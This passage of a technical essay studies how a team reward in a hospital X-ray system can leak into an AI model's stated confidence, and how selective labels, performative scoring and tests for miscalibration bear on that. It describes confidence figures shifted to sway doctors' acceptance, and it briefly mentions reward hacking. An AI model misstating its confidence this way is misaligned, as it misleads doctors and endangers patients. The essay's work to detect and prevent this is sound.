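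The edited responses also kept the model's confidence figures consistent. About a fifth of responses stated a confidence during the reasoning as well as at the end. In those responses, the two figures differed by more than 20 points 28% of the time with a rival method that trained only the final figure, and 0.1% of the time after self-distillation. If a hospital trained only the final figure, its doctors might see an accurate 0.20 below reasoning that ends "maybe around 60%".

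Self-distillation alone, however, doesn't keep stated confidence separate from the team reward. The model then produces its confidence figure with the same weights as the rest of its output, so later training on the team reward can shift the figure again. To prevent this, developers would have to distil after the last change to those weights, or put all later team training in a separate module.

Before turning to fine-tuning, Xi and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a reward like RLCR's. In their longest run, of 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. ECE varied between 0.12 and 0.22 as accuracy changed. Fine-tuning the same starting model on edited responses lowered its ECE on TriviaQA to 0.031.

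Damani and colleagues changed their models' stated confidence with a Brier reward, and Xi and colleagues describe their own attempts as lightly tuned, so the run doesn't show that a Brier reward can't work. One reward covered both the answer and the confidence, so the run doesn't test separate rewards either. One possible explanation for the result is that the model rarely wrote a low confidence figure. Reinforcement learning can only make a figure more likely if the model already produces it sometimes, whereas fine-tuning supplies the new figure directly.

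### Which part to train last

With a frozen backbone, the natural order is to train the diagnosis first, then the confidence head, then the guidance module. Applying the team reward last is safe because it can change only the guidance module, and the module learns from the confidence figures that doctors will see. The order is harder to choose when the team reward also trains the backbone.

If team training comes last in that case, the head becomes outdated because its inputs have changed, as happens with a frozen head. Refitting the head last removes its average error, but the guidance module was trained on the old figures. Suppose the module learned to write "accept" at 0.75 or above, and refitting corrects an image's report from 0.80 to 0.70. The module will then write "check" for that image, although nothing about the doctor or the diagnosis has changed. A better sequence is to finish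 team training of the backbone, freeze it, refit the head and then retrain only the guidance module.

Alternating between the two signals keeps both parts roughly up to date. In the earlier example, team training moved the report by 0.002 per step, so refitting the head every ten steps would limit the error to about 0.02. But each refit requires newly labelled diagnoses, and the guidance module has to learn from figures that keep changing. Refitting also can't recover information that the backbone has lost. Developers who alternate should still finish by freezing the backbone and fitting the head one last time.

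Ma and colleagues tested training confidence last, using GRPO for 120 steps and then the Brier score alone for 80 more. This seems to be their variant without "on-policy" calibration, which had an accuracy of 56.3% and an ECE of 0.223, compared with 60.8% and 0.128 for DCPO. They conclude that calibrating afterwards can interfere with reasoning the model has already learned. But plain GRPO with stated confidence had an accuracy of only 57.4%, so most of the accuracy gap to DCPO existed before the Brier training began. ECE fell from 0.372 to 0.223. The Brier training also changed the whole network, whereas training only a head could not have lowered accuracy.

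### Refitting after every change to the backbone

A head is trained on the internal states of a particular network. If that network changes, the same values may no longer represent the same thing. Gan and colleagues retrained their heads after fine-tuning the model for a new set of websites. Xi and colleagues had to recheck theirs even without changing any weights. When they sampled more varied responses, the distribution of internal states shifted, and for one of the two models the best layer for reading the signal changed.

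The head can also become inaccurate while its inputs stay the same. Suppose an update to the final diagnosis layer raises accuracy on some images from 70% to 80%. The backbone's internal state doesn't change, so the head still reports 0.70, which is now 0.10 too low. Refitting the head therefore requires new diagnoses from the updated model, each labeled right or wrong, because the old labels reflect the previous version's accuracy.

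A high AUROC after a change doesn't by itself justify skipping the refit. Xi and colleagues took the head they had fitted on TriviaQA, where the Qwen model was right 73% of the time, and applied it to mathematics problems, where the model was right 94% of the time. The head still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864, but its probabilities were badly wrong, with an ECE of 0.398.

Developers also need to check any processing between the backbone and the head. Alves and Vermeersch standardized each feature with a mean and standard deviation that they kept fixed after fitting. If a hospital continuously updated these values from the cases in team training, a change in the mix of patients would change the confidence reported for the same image, even with every trained weight frozen.

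Training the head takes little computation. Alves and Vermeersch needed six hours on one graphics processor to collect the internal states for nearly 99,000 questions, and less than two minutes to fit the head. In a hospital, getting the labels would be the hard part, since confirming whether a diagnosis was right may take further tests or months of follow-up.

### Partial precedents

Some systems already keep a probability estimate separate from the rule that acts on it. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (Liang and Kawaguchi, 2026) studies a program that can accept its current answer, return a more conservative one or spend more computation. For each action, a small head estimates the chance of success. Liang and Kawaguchi trained the heads on recorded outcomes using log loss and calibrated them on separate cases. A formula then subtracts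 penalties for computation and uncertainty, and the program takes the action with the highest result.

Caution and the penalty for computation therefore affect the decision without changing the probability estimates. On mathematics problems, the program had an average utility (success minus the computation penalty) of 0.715 while using 55% of the maximum computation. The best fixed policy chosen in advance had an average utility of 0.707 while using 78%. The program also used less computation than fitted Q, a standard method that learns the value of each action directly, in all four repeated runs, and the differences in utility were small and mixed. Keeping the penalty out of the probability estimates did not clearly reduce utility in this setting.

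The separation is less complete for the head that covers spending more computation, because its label records whether the answer eventually succeeds, and that depends on what the program does next. The CT scan example had the same problem, but the heads for the two final actions avoid it. No person took part, and the rule was not trained on rewards from joint decisions.

COREA pairs a small language model with a larger one. A calibration reward trains the small model's stated confidence, and the system passes a question to the larger model when that confidence falls below a fixed threshold. This single number takes the place of a guidance module. Because the threshold is fixed, no reward for the joint result can distort the stated confidence, but the system also can't learn to treat particular groups of users or questions differently.

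Developers could choose such a threshold by measuring joint results, which would be the simplest form of team training. Even a single threshold can fit the cases used to choose it too closely. When Alves and Vermeersch set a threshold on one of their text-only predictors to reach 97% accuracy, accuracy on held-out cases was 94.2%, so the error rate was nearly twice their target. The head's thresholds, though, met their targets on held-out cases.

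OpenAI's confessions method rewards the main answer and the confession separately, but one model writes both with the same weights, so training on the main answer can still change how the model confesses. The method is therefore closer to DCPO's masks than to a frozen backbone. The Brier score can grade a confidence report by comparing the stated number with an observed outcome, whereas a confession's reward depends on the judge recognizing what the model did.

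None of these systems combines a confidence report trained only by a scoring rule with a separate guidance module trained by a reward for joint human-AI decisions. That combination is the core of the proposal and appears to be untested.

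## Leaks through inputs, labels and model selection

Even if no gradient passes between the team reward and the confidence head, the head still depends on its inputs, its labels and the developers' choice of which version to release. Team training can influence all three without changing any weight that produces the confidence report. The same is true when a separate model reports confidence.

### Text shaped by team training

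Suppose a separate model reports confidence after reading the X-ray and the adviser's written assessment, and the team reward trains the adviser's wording. Under a proper score, the model's best report is still the probability that the diagnosis is right given everything it has read. With unlimited labelled data, persuasive text wouldn't harm calibration, because the model would learn how often the diagnosis is right when each phrase appears.

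Team training can make a confidence model inaccurate by changing the text it reads, if the confidence model was trained on limited or outdated data. Suppose the adviser at first writes "a textbook case" on 20% of images, and its diagnoses are right 90% of the time on those images and 65% of the time on the rest. A confidence model that relies on the phrase reports 0.90 when it appears and 0.65 when it doesn't. Doctors accept a diagnosis more readily after reading the phrase, so team training leads the adviser to add it to half of the remaining images, regardless of difficulty. The phrase now appears on 60% of images, and only 73% of those diagnoses are right, so the reported confidence of 0.90 is 17 percentage points too high.

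Retraining the confidence model on the new text would bring the reports to 0.73 and 0.65. They would be calibrated again, but their resolution would have fallen from 0.010 to less than 0.002, because the phrase no longer identifies the easy images. A model that could judge difficulty from the X-ray itself would lose less resolution.

Retraining also takes time and labels. With 25 labelled examples of a new phrase, the estimate of its accuracy has a standard error of about nine percentage points. These errors would average out if the adviser chose phrases at random. But if high stated confidence gets advice accepted and acceptance helps the team, the phrases that earn the most reward will tend to be those whose accuracy the confidence model overestimates.

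Presentation alone can greatly change a language model's confidence in an answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models multiple-choice questions with a proposed answer, shown either as the model's own earlier reply or as the user's. The answers were identical, but average confidence was higher for the "own" answers, by 18 points when models gave a percentage and by 27 points when they gave verbal ratings such as "high". Presenting the model's answer as the user's improved calibration.

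The evidence on particular phrases is weaker. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, used the wording of nine models' reasoning to predict the probability each model then gave its chosen option. For one model, "looking" had the largest weight of any single word in predicting confidence but zero weight in predicting accuracy. When they told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to confidence, one model's ECE fell from 0.245 to 0.079, but its accuracy also fell, from 62% to 25%. Telling models to use the phrases also lowered ECE in five of the nine models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the phrases cause overconfidence.

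### Reporting before or after the guidance

The obvious protection is to produce the confidence report before the team-trained text exists. The drawback depends on how much other information the report then misses. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models for their confidence before and after answering. On mathematics, averaged across GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ECE fell from 0.29 before answering to 0.21 after, and AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77. Open models improved less, with ECE falling from 0.33 to 0.28 and AUROC rising from 0.59 to 0.62.

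*CALIBER* makes a closer comparison of two training methods that both use the model's success rate over repeated attempts at a problem as the target. On mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.68 when it stated its confidence before reasoning and 0.79 when it did so after answering. A 30-billion-parameter model had AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.79, although the confidence it stated before reasoning had an ECE of only 0.023.

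These drawbacks come from reporting confidence before the answer. The hospital's system can avoid them by diagnosing first, then reporting confidence, then writing the guidance. The confidence report can then use the evidence in the diagnosis and misses only the advice, which is usually little help in judging whether the diagnosis is right. The advice may help more if the guidance module receives information the confidence model doesn't, such as the doctor's notes, but those notes could go directly to the confidence model.

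The choice is harder when the team reward also trains the explanation that leads to the diagnosis. Developers could give the confidence model only the conclusion, such as "Diagnosis: pneumonia", but this removes any evidence in the reasoning along with the persuasive wording. Or they could adapt Kale's method, which trains a predictor on the model's internal state before the answer to imitate a probe that reads the state after the answer. The predictor recovered much of the improvement in calibration. In the hospital, developers would have to train the probe on explanations written before team training, because otherwise the predictor would imitate probe outputs that the team reward had already influenced.

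A doctor can also ask the model for its confidence again after reading the advice. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tracked models' confidence through rounds of persuasion and found that it fell progressively when a model eventually changed its answer. The second figure may therefore reflect the conversation as well as the X-ray, so the interface should keep the original figure visible.

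### Labels taken from the joint decision

The Brier score can train the confidence head only on diagnoses that have labels, and the easiest label for a hospital to record is whether the final decision was right. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time on some kind of image, and doctors check all of these images and reach the right diagnosis 90% of the time. If the database marks a case "correct" whenever the final diagnosis is right, the head learns to report 0.90, which is the team's accuracy and 50 percentage points higher than the model's own.

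A doctor who trusts the reported confidence of 0.90 will accept the diagnosis and be right 40% of the time. The next round of labels will then lower the reported confidence until doctors start checking again. Better guidance also raises the share of cases marked correct, so the reported confidence rises even if the diagnoses are no better than before. The team reward has then changed the reported confidence through the database. Storing the model's original diagnosis and comparing it with the eventual finding fixes this.

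### Answers that nobody checks

Even with the right definition, some outcomes may be missing. Suppose the model gives 1,000 answers and the hospital follows up only those that doctors accept. They accept 600, of which 450 (75%) are right, and override 400, of which 150 (37.5%) are right. The model's true accuracy is 60%, but training on the recorded outcomes would teach it to state 75% confidence on average. If better guidance then leads doctors to accept only 500 answers, of which 84% are right, recorded accuracy rises to 84% while true accuracy stays at 60%.

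Filling the gaps by counting every override as a wrong answer and every acceptance as a right one would hide the problem. 60% of the answers would be labeled right, which happens to match the true accuracy, but 300 of the 1,000 labels would be false because doctors accepted 150 wrong answers and overrode 150 right ones.

Economists and computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. Partial verification bias is a closely related problem in medicine. *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling* explains that the definitive test for a disease is often expensive or invasive, so doctors mostly give it to patients whose first test was positive.

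Retraining can make the error very large. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) constructs a case in which a model retrained only on accepted cases ends up as far from the correct solution as its parameter range allows, even though its predictions don't affect anyone's outcome. The example uses a one-parameter model that can't fit both of its two groups, so it doesn't show that errors this large are typical.

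How much harm selection does depends on why doctors accept. Suppose 500 of the images are clear, with 90% of diagnoses right, and 500 are blurred, with 30% right. Doctors accept 90% of the diagnoses on clear images and 30% on blurred ones, for no reason other than clarity. That gives exactly the totals above:

| | Accepted | Right among accepted | Weight | Weighted answers | Weighted right answers |
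|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 450 | 405 | 1/0.9 | 500 | 450 |
| Blurred | 150 | 45 | 1/0.3 | 500 | 150 |
| Total | 600 | 450 | | 1,000 | 600 |

Weighting each accepted case by the inverse of its chance of acceptance recovers the true 60%. A confidence head that receives clarity as an input would learn the correct 0.90 and 0.30 even without the weights.

Now suppose that all 1,000 images look alike to the model, and doctors decide from the patients' histories, which the system doesn't record. The accurate report is 0.60 for every image, but training on the accepted cases teaches the model to report 0.75, and the right weights can't be worked out from the data. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) makes this point about loan officers. Their impressions of applicants aren't recorded, so analysts can't fill in the missing outcomes without bias.

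*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the experts used. For example, they can fail when doctors override every diagnosis of some kind, which leaves no accepted case to weight up. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the experts' agreement to fill in such labels. This has a drawback for a confidence head, because the doctors' agreement is itself a product of team training if the guidance module persuaded them to override.

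Checking the outcomes of a random sample removes the need to model why doctors override answers. If the hospital follows up a random tenth of the overridden answers, it will check 40 and find about 15 right. Counting each checked answer ten times gives an estimated 150 right answers out of 400, and an overall accuracy of 60% with a standard error of about three points. Checking a quarter of the overridden answers reduces that error to about two points. The method assumes that the selection is random, that patients complete the follow-up and that the check establishes whether the original diagnosis was right. Large weights, such as counting each answer ten times, also make the training signal noisier. Arifin and Yusof (2025) note in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* that an earlier method based on such weights had low bias but higher standard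 errors than competing methods.

If random checks are impossible, differences between doctors can help. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a case one person rejects might have been accepted by another. The cases a strict doctor overrides then resemble some that a lenient colleague accepted and the hospital followed up. The comparison requires patients to reach doctors more or less at random, so it fails if the hospital sends difficult cases to its most cautious doctors.

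Developers can also limit the damage without knowing the missing labels. In the example, the model's accuracy must be between 45%, if none of the overridden answers were right, and 85%, if all were. If developers know that between 30% and 50% were right, the range narrows to 57–65%. Valdrighi and colleagues build such intervals into training by using a pessimistic loss for cases without labels. In a lending experiment, this performed nearly as well as training with every label. Their guarantee limits the distance from the full-label solution but doesn't ensure calibration. If the interval runs from 0 to 1 and the loss is log loss, their pessimistic loss is lowest when the model reports 0.5 on every unlabelled case, whatever the truth.

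A trial that randomizes the *advice* doesn't solve this problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes showing people the AI's recommendation in randomly chosen cases. D'Amour explains that this can measure how much the recommendations change the quality of human decisions, provided that outcomes depend only on what people decide, not how they decide it. The trial can only set bounds on how well the AI would do alone, because some outcomes remain missing. The hospital could use such a trial to evaluate its guidance module, but would still need random checks for its confidence head.

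### Reports that change the event they predict

Proper scoring rules assume that the forecaster can't influence the event, which wasn't true in the CT scan example. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states this assumption explicitly. A forecast that influences the event is called performative.

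Suppose the hospital scores the report against whether the case ends well, and let f(c) be the chance of that when the doctor sees a report of c. The expected Brier penalty is f(c)(1 − c)² + (1 − f(c))c². Setting its slope to zero gives

c − f(c) = f′(c)(c − ½).

If the report has no influence on the result, f′ is zero and the highest-scoring report is accurate. Suppose instead that a report of 0.70 would be accurate, and that each ten-point increase in the report raises the chance of a good result by two points because doctors start treatment sooner. The highest-scoring report is then 0.77, although the chance of a good result is only 0.71. If each ten-point increase instead lowers the chance by two points because doctors become careless, the highest-scoring report is 0.67 and the actual chance is 0.71.

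In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that every strictly proper rule has this weakness in some situations. Under fairly mild conditions, the report with the best expected score is almost never accurate unless it is 0 or 1. In their simulations with the Brier score and five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a class of rules that avoids it in his model.

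For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a suitable scoring rule can make the forecast's error as small as desired if the forecast has limited influence on the outcome. But the required rules penalize the same error exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on one might learn little about the probabilities where the penalty is small. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

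Their more practical remedy is a training procedure that updates the forecast while holding the distribution of outcomes fixed, then observes the new outcomes and repeats. Under suitable conditions, this leads to a forecast that is accurate once people have reacted to it. Regression on recorded outcomes, as in CREDO, fits this remedy because it treats each outcome as given. Reinforcement learning with a Brier reward instead samples a report, lets the doctor react and scores the report against the resulting outcome, so it also rewards reports that make the outcome easier to predict.

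Whether the answer is correct is a better event to score than whether the case ends well. The X-ray and the diagnosis determine whether the answer is correct before the doctor reads the report. Improving the guidance would change the chance that the case ends well, so even an accurate forecast of that outcome would be the wrong number for the proposal. Scoring correctness is better only if the confidence score can't train the diagnosis, since that could lead to the reward hacking that Tan and colleagues describe.

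A hospital that wants a forecast of the result could ask the model for two, one assuming the doctor accepts the diagnosis and one assuming she checks it. Both forecasts would then stay meaningful whichever option she chose. But the hospital would observe the result only for the option she took, which brings back the problem of missing labels.

### Choosing a checkpoint, prompt or threshold

Developers usually save several versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and release the one that does best on some test. If that test is the team's result, the choice can favour overstatement even if training is unbiased on average. Suppose ten checkpoints have calibration biases that are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the team's score rises with bias. The checkpoint with the best team score then has the largest bias, which for ten checkpoints is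 on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, an overstatement of about 0.03. With a hundred checkpoints, the average overstatement is about 0.05.

Noise weakens the effect. With a marginal team benefit of 0.4, a bias of 0.02 raises the team's score by only 0.008, while the standard error on 1,000 new cases is about 0.014. If the checkpoints are otherwise equally good, the expected overstatement falls to about 0.015. Testing each checkpoint on 10,000 cases raises it to 0.027, because more precise scores make it easier to identify the checkpoint that overstates most.

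*CALIBER* illustrates a safer rule. It evaluated a checkpoint every 100 steps and chose the one with the best combined rank on ECE and AUROC. It used the same mathematics problems for this choice and for its main results, which probably inflates those results a little, but the other test sets played no part in the choice. With separate modules, the hospital could choose the confidence head by its Brier score, freeze it, and then choose the guidance module by the team's result. A language model that writes both guidance and confidence reports with one set of weights doesn't allow this, because choosing a checkpoint for one also determines the other.

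Prompts create the same risk, possibly on a larger scale. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how stable models' stated confidence was under reworded prompts. The average stability score was 0.986 when the request for an answer was reworded and 0.913 when the request for confidence was reworded. If ten wordings of the confidence request produce biases with a standard deviation of 0.05, choosing the one with the best team result would overstate confidence by an expected 0.08.

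The closest tested example is the display that Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted to people's final accuracy. They adjusted only the display, so a stop-gradient inside the model would have made no difference.

Thresholds are harmless if they only decide when the guidance module writes "accept", but riskier if they determine how the interface describes confidence. Suppose accurate reports are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and the screen shows "confident" for anything above 0.8. Diagnoses with that label are right 90% of the time. If developers lower the cutoff to 0.6 because doctors do better with it, that figure falls to 80%, although no reported number has changed.

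Refitting the report on newly labelled cases after the final choice can correct an average overstatement, but not a loss of resolution.

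## Testing calibration where the team reward would push

However the team reward influences the model's report, it raises stated confidence on cases where a higher figure helps the team and lowers it on cases where a lower figure helps. In a hospital with both kinds of case, the two errors can cancel and make the overall calibration score look perfect.

Suppose half the X-rays are bedside images, taken with a portable machine, and half are clinic images. Doctors accept the model's diagnosis when its stated confidence is at least 0.65 for bedside images and at least 0.75 for clinic images. The model states its confidence to one decimal place.

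| | Bedside images | Clinic images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Doctors right alone | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Team right with accurate reports (0.6 and 0.8) | 50% (doctors check) | 80% (doctors accept) | 65% |
| Team right with a report of 0.7 on every image | 60% (doctors accept) | 90% (doctors check) | 75% |

Reporting 0.7 on every image raises team accuracy by ten points. It also gives an ECE of zero, because 70% of all diagnoses are right. Yet the report is 0.10 too high on every bedside image and 0.10 too low on every clinic image. The Brier score worsens from 0.20 to 0.21, but only through a loss of resolution. Developers could easily attribute that loss to difficult images.

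Errors of this kind occur in practice, even without a team reward. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) looked at a language model's answers to computer-security questions with confidence figures between 70% and 80%. Average confidence was 76.1%, close to the accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% where the model had considered several plausible answers in its reasoning, and 90.6% on the other 53 answers, although average confidence was almost the same in both groups.

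### Relating the errors to the benefit

Testing whether the team reward affects stated confidence requires three numbers for each case: the stated confidence c, the outcome y, and an estimate b of the marginal team benefit of stating higher confidence. The residual y − c is negative on average where stated confidence is too high. If the team reward leaks into stated confidence, residuals should therefore be negative on average where b is positive and positive where b is negative.

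With fixed thresholds, the slope of the team reward at exactly 0.70 is zero for both kinds of image, so developers should average it over the range through which the report could have moved. Between 0.60 and 0.80, team accuracy rises by 0.10 on bedside images and falls by 0.10 on clinic images, so b is 0.5 and −0.5. The test statistic is

z = Σbᵢ(yᵢ − cᵢ) / √(Σbᵢ²cᵢ(1 − cᵢ)).

The numerator is the sum of the residuals, weighted by benefit. The denominator is the standard deviation that sum would have if every report were accurate. In that case, z would fall outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. With 200 images of each kind, the expected numerator is −20 and the denominator is about 4.6, so z is about −4.4. Without the weights, the expected sum would be zero.

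A straight line fitted to these residuals has a slope of −0.2 in b. Under the formula for a combined reward, c = p + wV′(c)/2, the slope would be −w/2, so the distortion is about as large as a team reward with a weight of 0.4 would cause.

The benefit estimates have to come from cases that aren't in the test. Benefit depends on how much more accurate the model is than the doctors, so a lucky run of correct diagnoses on bedside images would raise both the residuals and the estimated benefit. This would create a positive relationship between the two that could hide a leak.

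Ordinary overconfidence can also look like team pressure. If the model overstates all its reports of 0.9, and most of those reports fall where the benefit is positive, z will be negative whatever the cause. Comparing only cases with the same stated confidence avoids this. *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation* (2022) develops significance tests for comparing a subgroup with the full population at similar scores. However, this comparison would miss a leak that raised every report of 0.7 by the same amount, so developers need results both with and without the restriction to equal stated confidence.

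### Calibration within many groups

The targeted test checks one consequence of a stronger property, multicalibration. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced it as a protection against discrimination. They imagined a lender that gives every member of a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan. That figure can be right on average for the community while harming the members who would repay. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. If g = 1 marks the members of a group, the condition is

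E[y − c | c = v, g = 1] = 0 for every report v and every group g.

A model that reports 0.7 on every X-ray fails this condition if the collection includes bedside images. If the condition holds for groups defined by the value of b, the model will also pass the targeted test, apart from chance variation.

A standard repair for reports that fail is to find the combination of group and report value with the largest error, move those reports to the observed accuracy, and repeat. In the example, two steps would restore 0.6 and 0.8, which recalibrating by report value alone could not do. But we can't tell from the repair whether the team reward caused the error, and further team training could bring the error back.

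Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. They point out that a model could be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states, and still be perfectly calibrated overall. They formed groups by clustering similar questions and by having the language model answer yes-or-no questions about each one. They also warn of overfitting, since some combinations of group and reported confidence contain very few cases.

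Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. Adding these groups to topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions answered by Qwen3-8B. Reasoning groups alone did better than topic groups alone on three of the sets and worse on the fourth.

Neither study involved a team reward or chose groups by their benefit to a team. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* comes closer to the second, because it groups by the person's own confidence, and the benefit to a team depends on how well that person would do alone.

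The number of groups a hospital could check grows quickly. With ten yes-or-no facts about each case, combinations of four facts define 3,360 groups. The targeted test instead focuses on the one pattern that pressure from the team reward is expected to produce.

Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, describe an audit that falls between these extremes. Evaluators choose features of the cases and a measure k of how similar two cases are. The audit estimates E[rr′k], the average product of two cases' residuals, weighted by their similarity. It detects only errors that are related to the chosen features. If the only feature is the benefit, and k is the product of the two cases' benefits, the result is (E[br])², the square of the average that the targeted test measures.

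### How many labelled cases it takes

To detect a shift of size d in one group at 5% significance with 80% power, evaluators need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p)/d²

labelled cases. At p = 0.7, that is about 660 cases for a shift of 0.05 and 4,100 for a shift of 0.02. An overstatement of 0.03, the size that choosing among ten checkpoints produced in an earlier example, would take about 1,800.

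The targeted test needs fewer labelled cases because it pools the groups. If reports are 0.05 too high on bedside images and 0.05 too low on clinic images, it needs about 660 cases in total instead of 660 of each kind. It needs the most labels when few cases have a large benefit in either direction. If such cases make up 5% of the hospital's images, evaluators labelling at random would need 13,200 labels to reach 660 of them. They can avoid most of this labelling by estimating the benefit before anyone knows the outcome and selecting high-benefit cases. They should choose at random within each level of benefit to avoid the selective labels problem.

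Several answers to the same question don't count as separate cases. Dey and colleagues note that such answers often share mistakes, and they treat the question as the sampling unit. If evaluators sample eight diagnoses per image and the residuals have a correlation of 0.5 within an image, 660 diagnoses carry about as much information as 150 independent ones.

### Bins and round numbers

Another problem with ECE is that it is usually positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. In a bin with 20 cases reported at 0.7, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.08 between confidence and accuracy. With 400 cases, the gap is about 0.02. ECE ignores the signs of these gaps, so they add up instead of cancelling. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier with samples of 200 cases and 15 bins,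 and the binned score was consistently high. A fall in ECE between two versions of a model may therefore be due only to a larger test set.

Bins can hide errors as well. If reports of 0.62 are right 68% of the time and reports of 0.68 are right 62% of the time, a bin with equal numbers of each shows no gap. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns about opposite residuals like these within a bin.

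Roelofs and colleagues found that calibration scores were less biased when bins held equal numbers of cases than when they had equal width. They also proposed using the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. They used each score to choose a recalibration method for ten image classifiers. The choice matched the one based on a fitted estimate of the true error for three classifiers with the standard score and for seven with theirs. *V-ECE* (2026) measures how much a fitted correction improves the reports on held-out data, so a poor fit can only lower the estimate.

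Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, measure calibration without bins. They sort cases by stated confidence, multiply each residual by the next one in the list and average the products. Chance errors average out because they are independent between cases, but miscalibration shared by neighbouring cases remains. The expected result is zero only if the model is calibrated. No estimator can be accurate for every possible model, and theirs can miss errors that change direction very rapidly along the list.

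Yet this score would also be about zero in the hospital example, because the residuals average out to zero across all the cases reported at 0.7. Sorting the cases by estimated benefit would reveal the problem, because bedside images would then be next to each other and the average product would be about 0.1² = 0.01. The targeted test doesn't need bins either, and its expected value is zero at any sample size if reports are accurate.

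Cancellation is more likely when a language model uses few distinct confidence figures. If thousands of cases share the figure 0.7, they will include both easy and hard ones. Alves and Vermeersch found that their model stated only eight distinct confidence figures across 10,705 answers. Fan and colleagues calculated how many equally common values would give the same concentration of reports as they observed. The number was below ten for plain GRPO, RLCR and DCPO, and the clustering was already visible before training.

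Clustering also changes how a small leak looks. A model that writes only tenths can't move a report from 0.70 to 0.72, but it can write 0.8 instead of 0.7 on a fifth of the cases, which raises the average by the same 0.02. The residual test still works, since it depends on averages. (Chatterjee and Barber's basic method assumes that no two reports are equal, but they provide a version for ties.)

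### New patients and repeated tests

Whether the errors cancel depends on the mix of cases. If the hospital opens a new intensive care unit and bedside images rise from half to 80% of the total, overall accuracy falls to 64%. The model still reports 0.7 confidence on every image, so the ECE rises from zero to 0.06 though the model hasn't changed. A developer who saw only the overall score might blame the new patients, although the errors on each kind of image are the same as before.

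A change of doctors can matter as much as a change of patients. If more accurate doctors take over the bedside images, overstating confidence there may stop helping the team, and a test based on the old benefit estimates would then look for errors in the wrong direction. Developers need recent estimates for the people who will use the model and labelled cases from the population it will serve. Fedorova and colleagues found that each of their corrected predictors worked best on the question set used to fit it, although those using features of the reasoning transferred fairly well to other sets.

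Testing many groups creates false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5% significance level, a perfectly calibrated model has a 64% chance of failing at least one test. Dividing the significance level by 20 lowers that chance to about 5%, but detecting a shift of 0.05 then requires about 1,250 labelled cases per group instead of 660.

A less demanding approach is to limit the expected share of false alarms among the groups flagged. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) and *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) both do this for subgroup audits, building on the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With 20 groups and a 10% limit, evaluators sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the kth with a threshold of 0.005k. They flag the group with the last p-value below its threshold, along with every group before it. The 2023 study justifies the weaker standard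 by arguing that a false flag does less harm than a false certificate of good performance.

The targeted test is a single test, so it avoids this problem if developers fix the benefit estimates in advance. The problem returns if they try five models of the doctors' behaviour and report the one with the most striking result. A passing result also needs a confidence interval. With 660 cases, the interval around a group's average error extends about 0.035 in each direction, so finding an error of zero doesn't rule out a leak of 0.03.

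### Failing without a leak

Suppose the hospital's model can't distinguish bedside from clinic images, perhaps because someone standardized the images before the model received them. The accurate report is then 0.7 on every image. The model fails the targeted test exactly as before, even though no team reward has influenced it.

Missing information doesn't always produce this pattern. Among cases with the same report, let p and h be the accuracy of the model and the doctors on each kind of case, and suppose doctors' acceptance responds equally to confidence on all of them. The benefit is then proportional to p − h, and its covariance with the residuals is proportional to

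Var(p) − Cov(p, h).

If the doctors are equally good at every kind of case, Cov(p, h) is zero and the relationship is positive, the opposite of what we would expect from leakage. The relationship is negative only if the doctors' accuracy rises faster than the model's from one kind of case to another. In the example, the doctors' accuracy rises twice as fast, from 50% to 90% while the model's rises from 60% to 80%. This is quite plausible in a hospital, where a clearer image or a longer patient history may help a doctor more than it helps a model.

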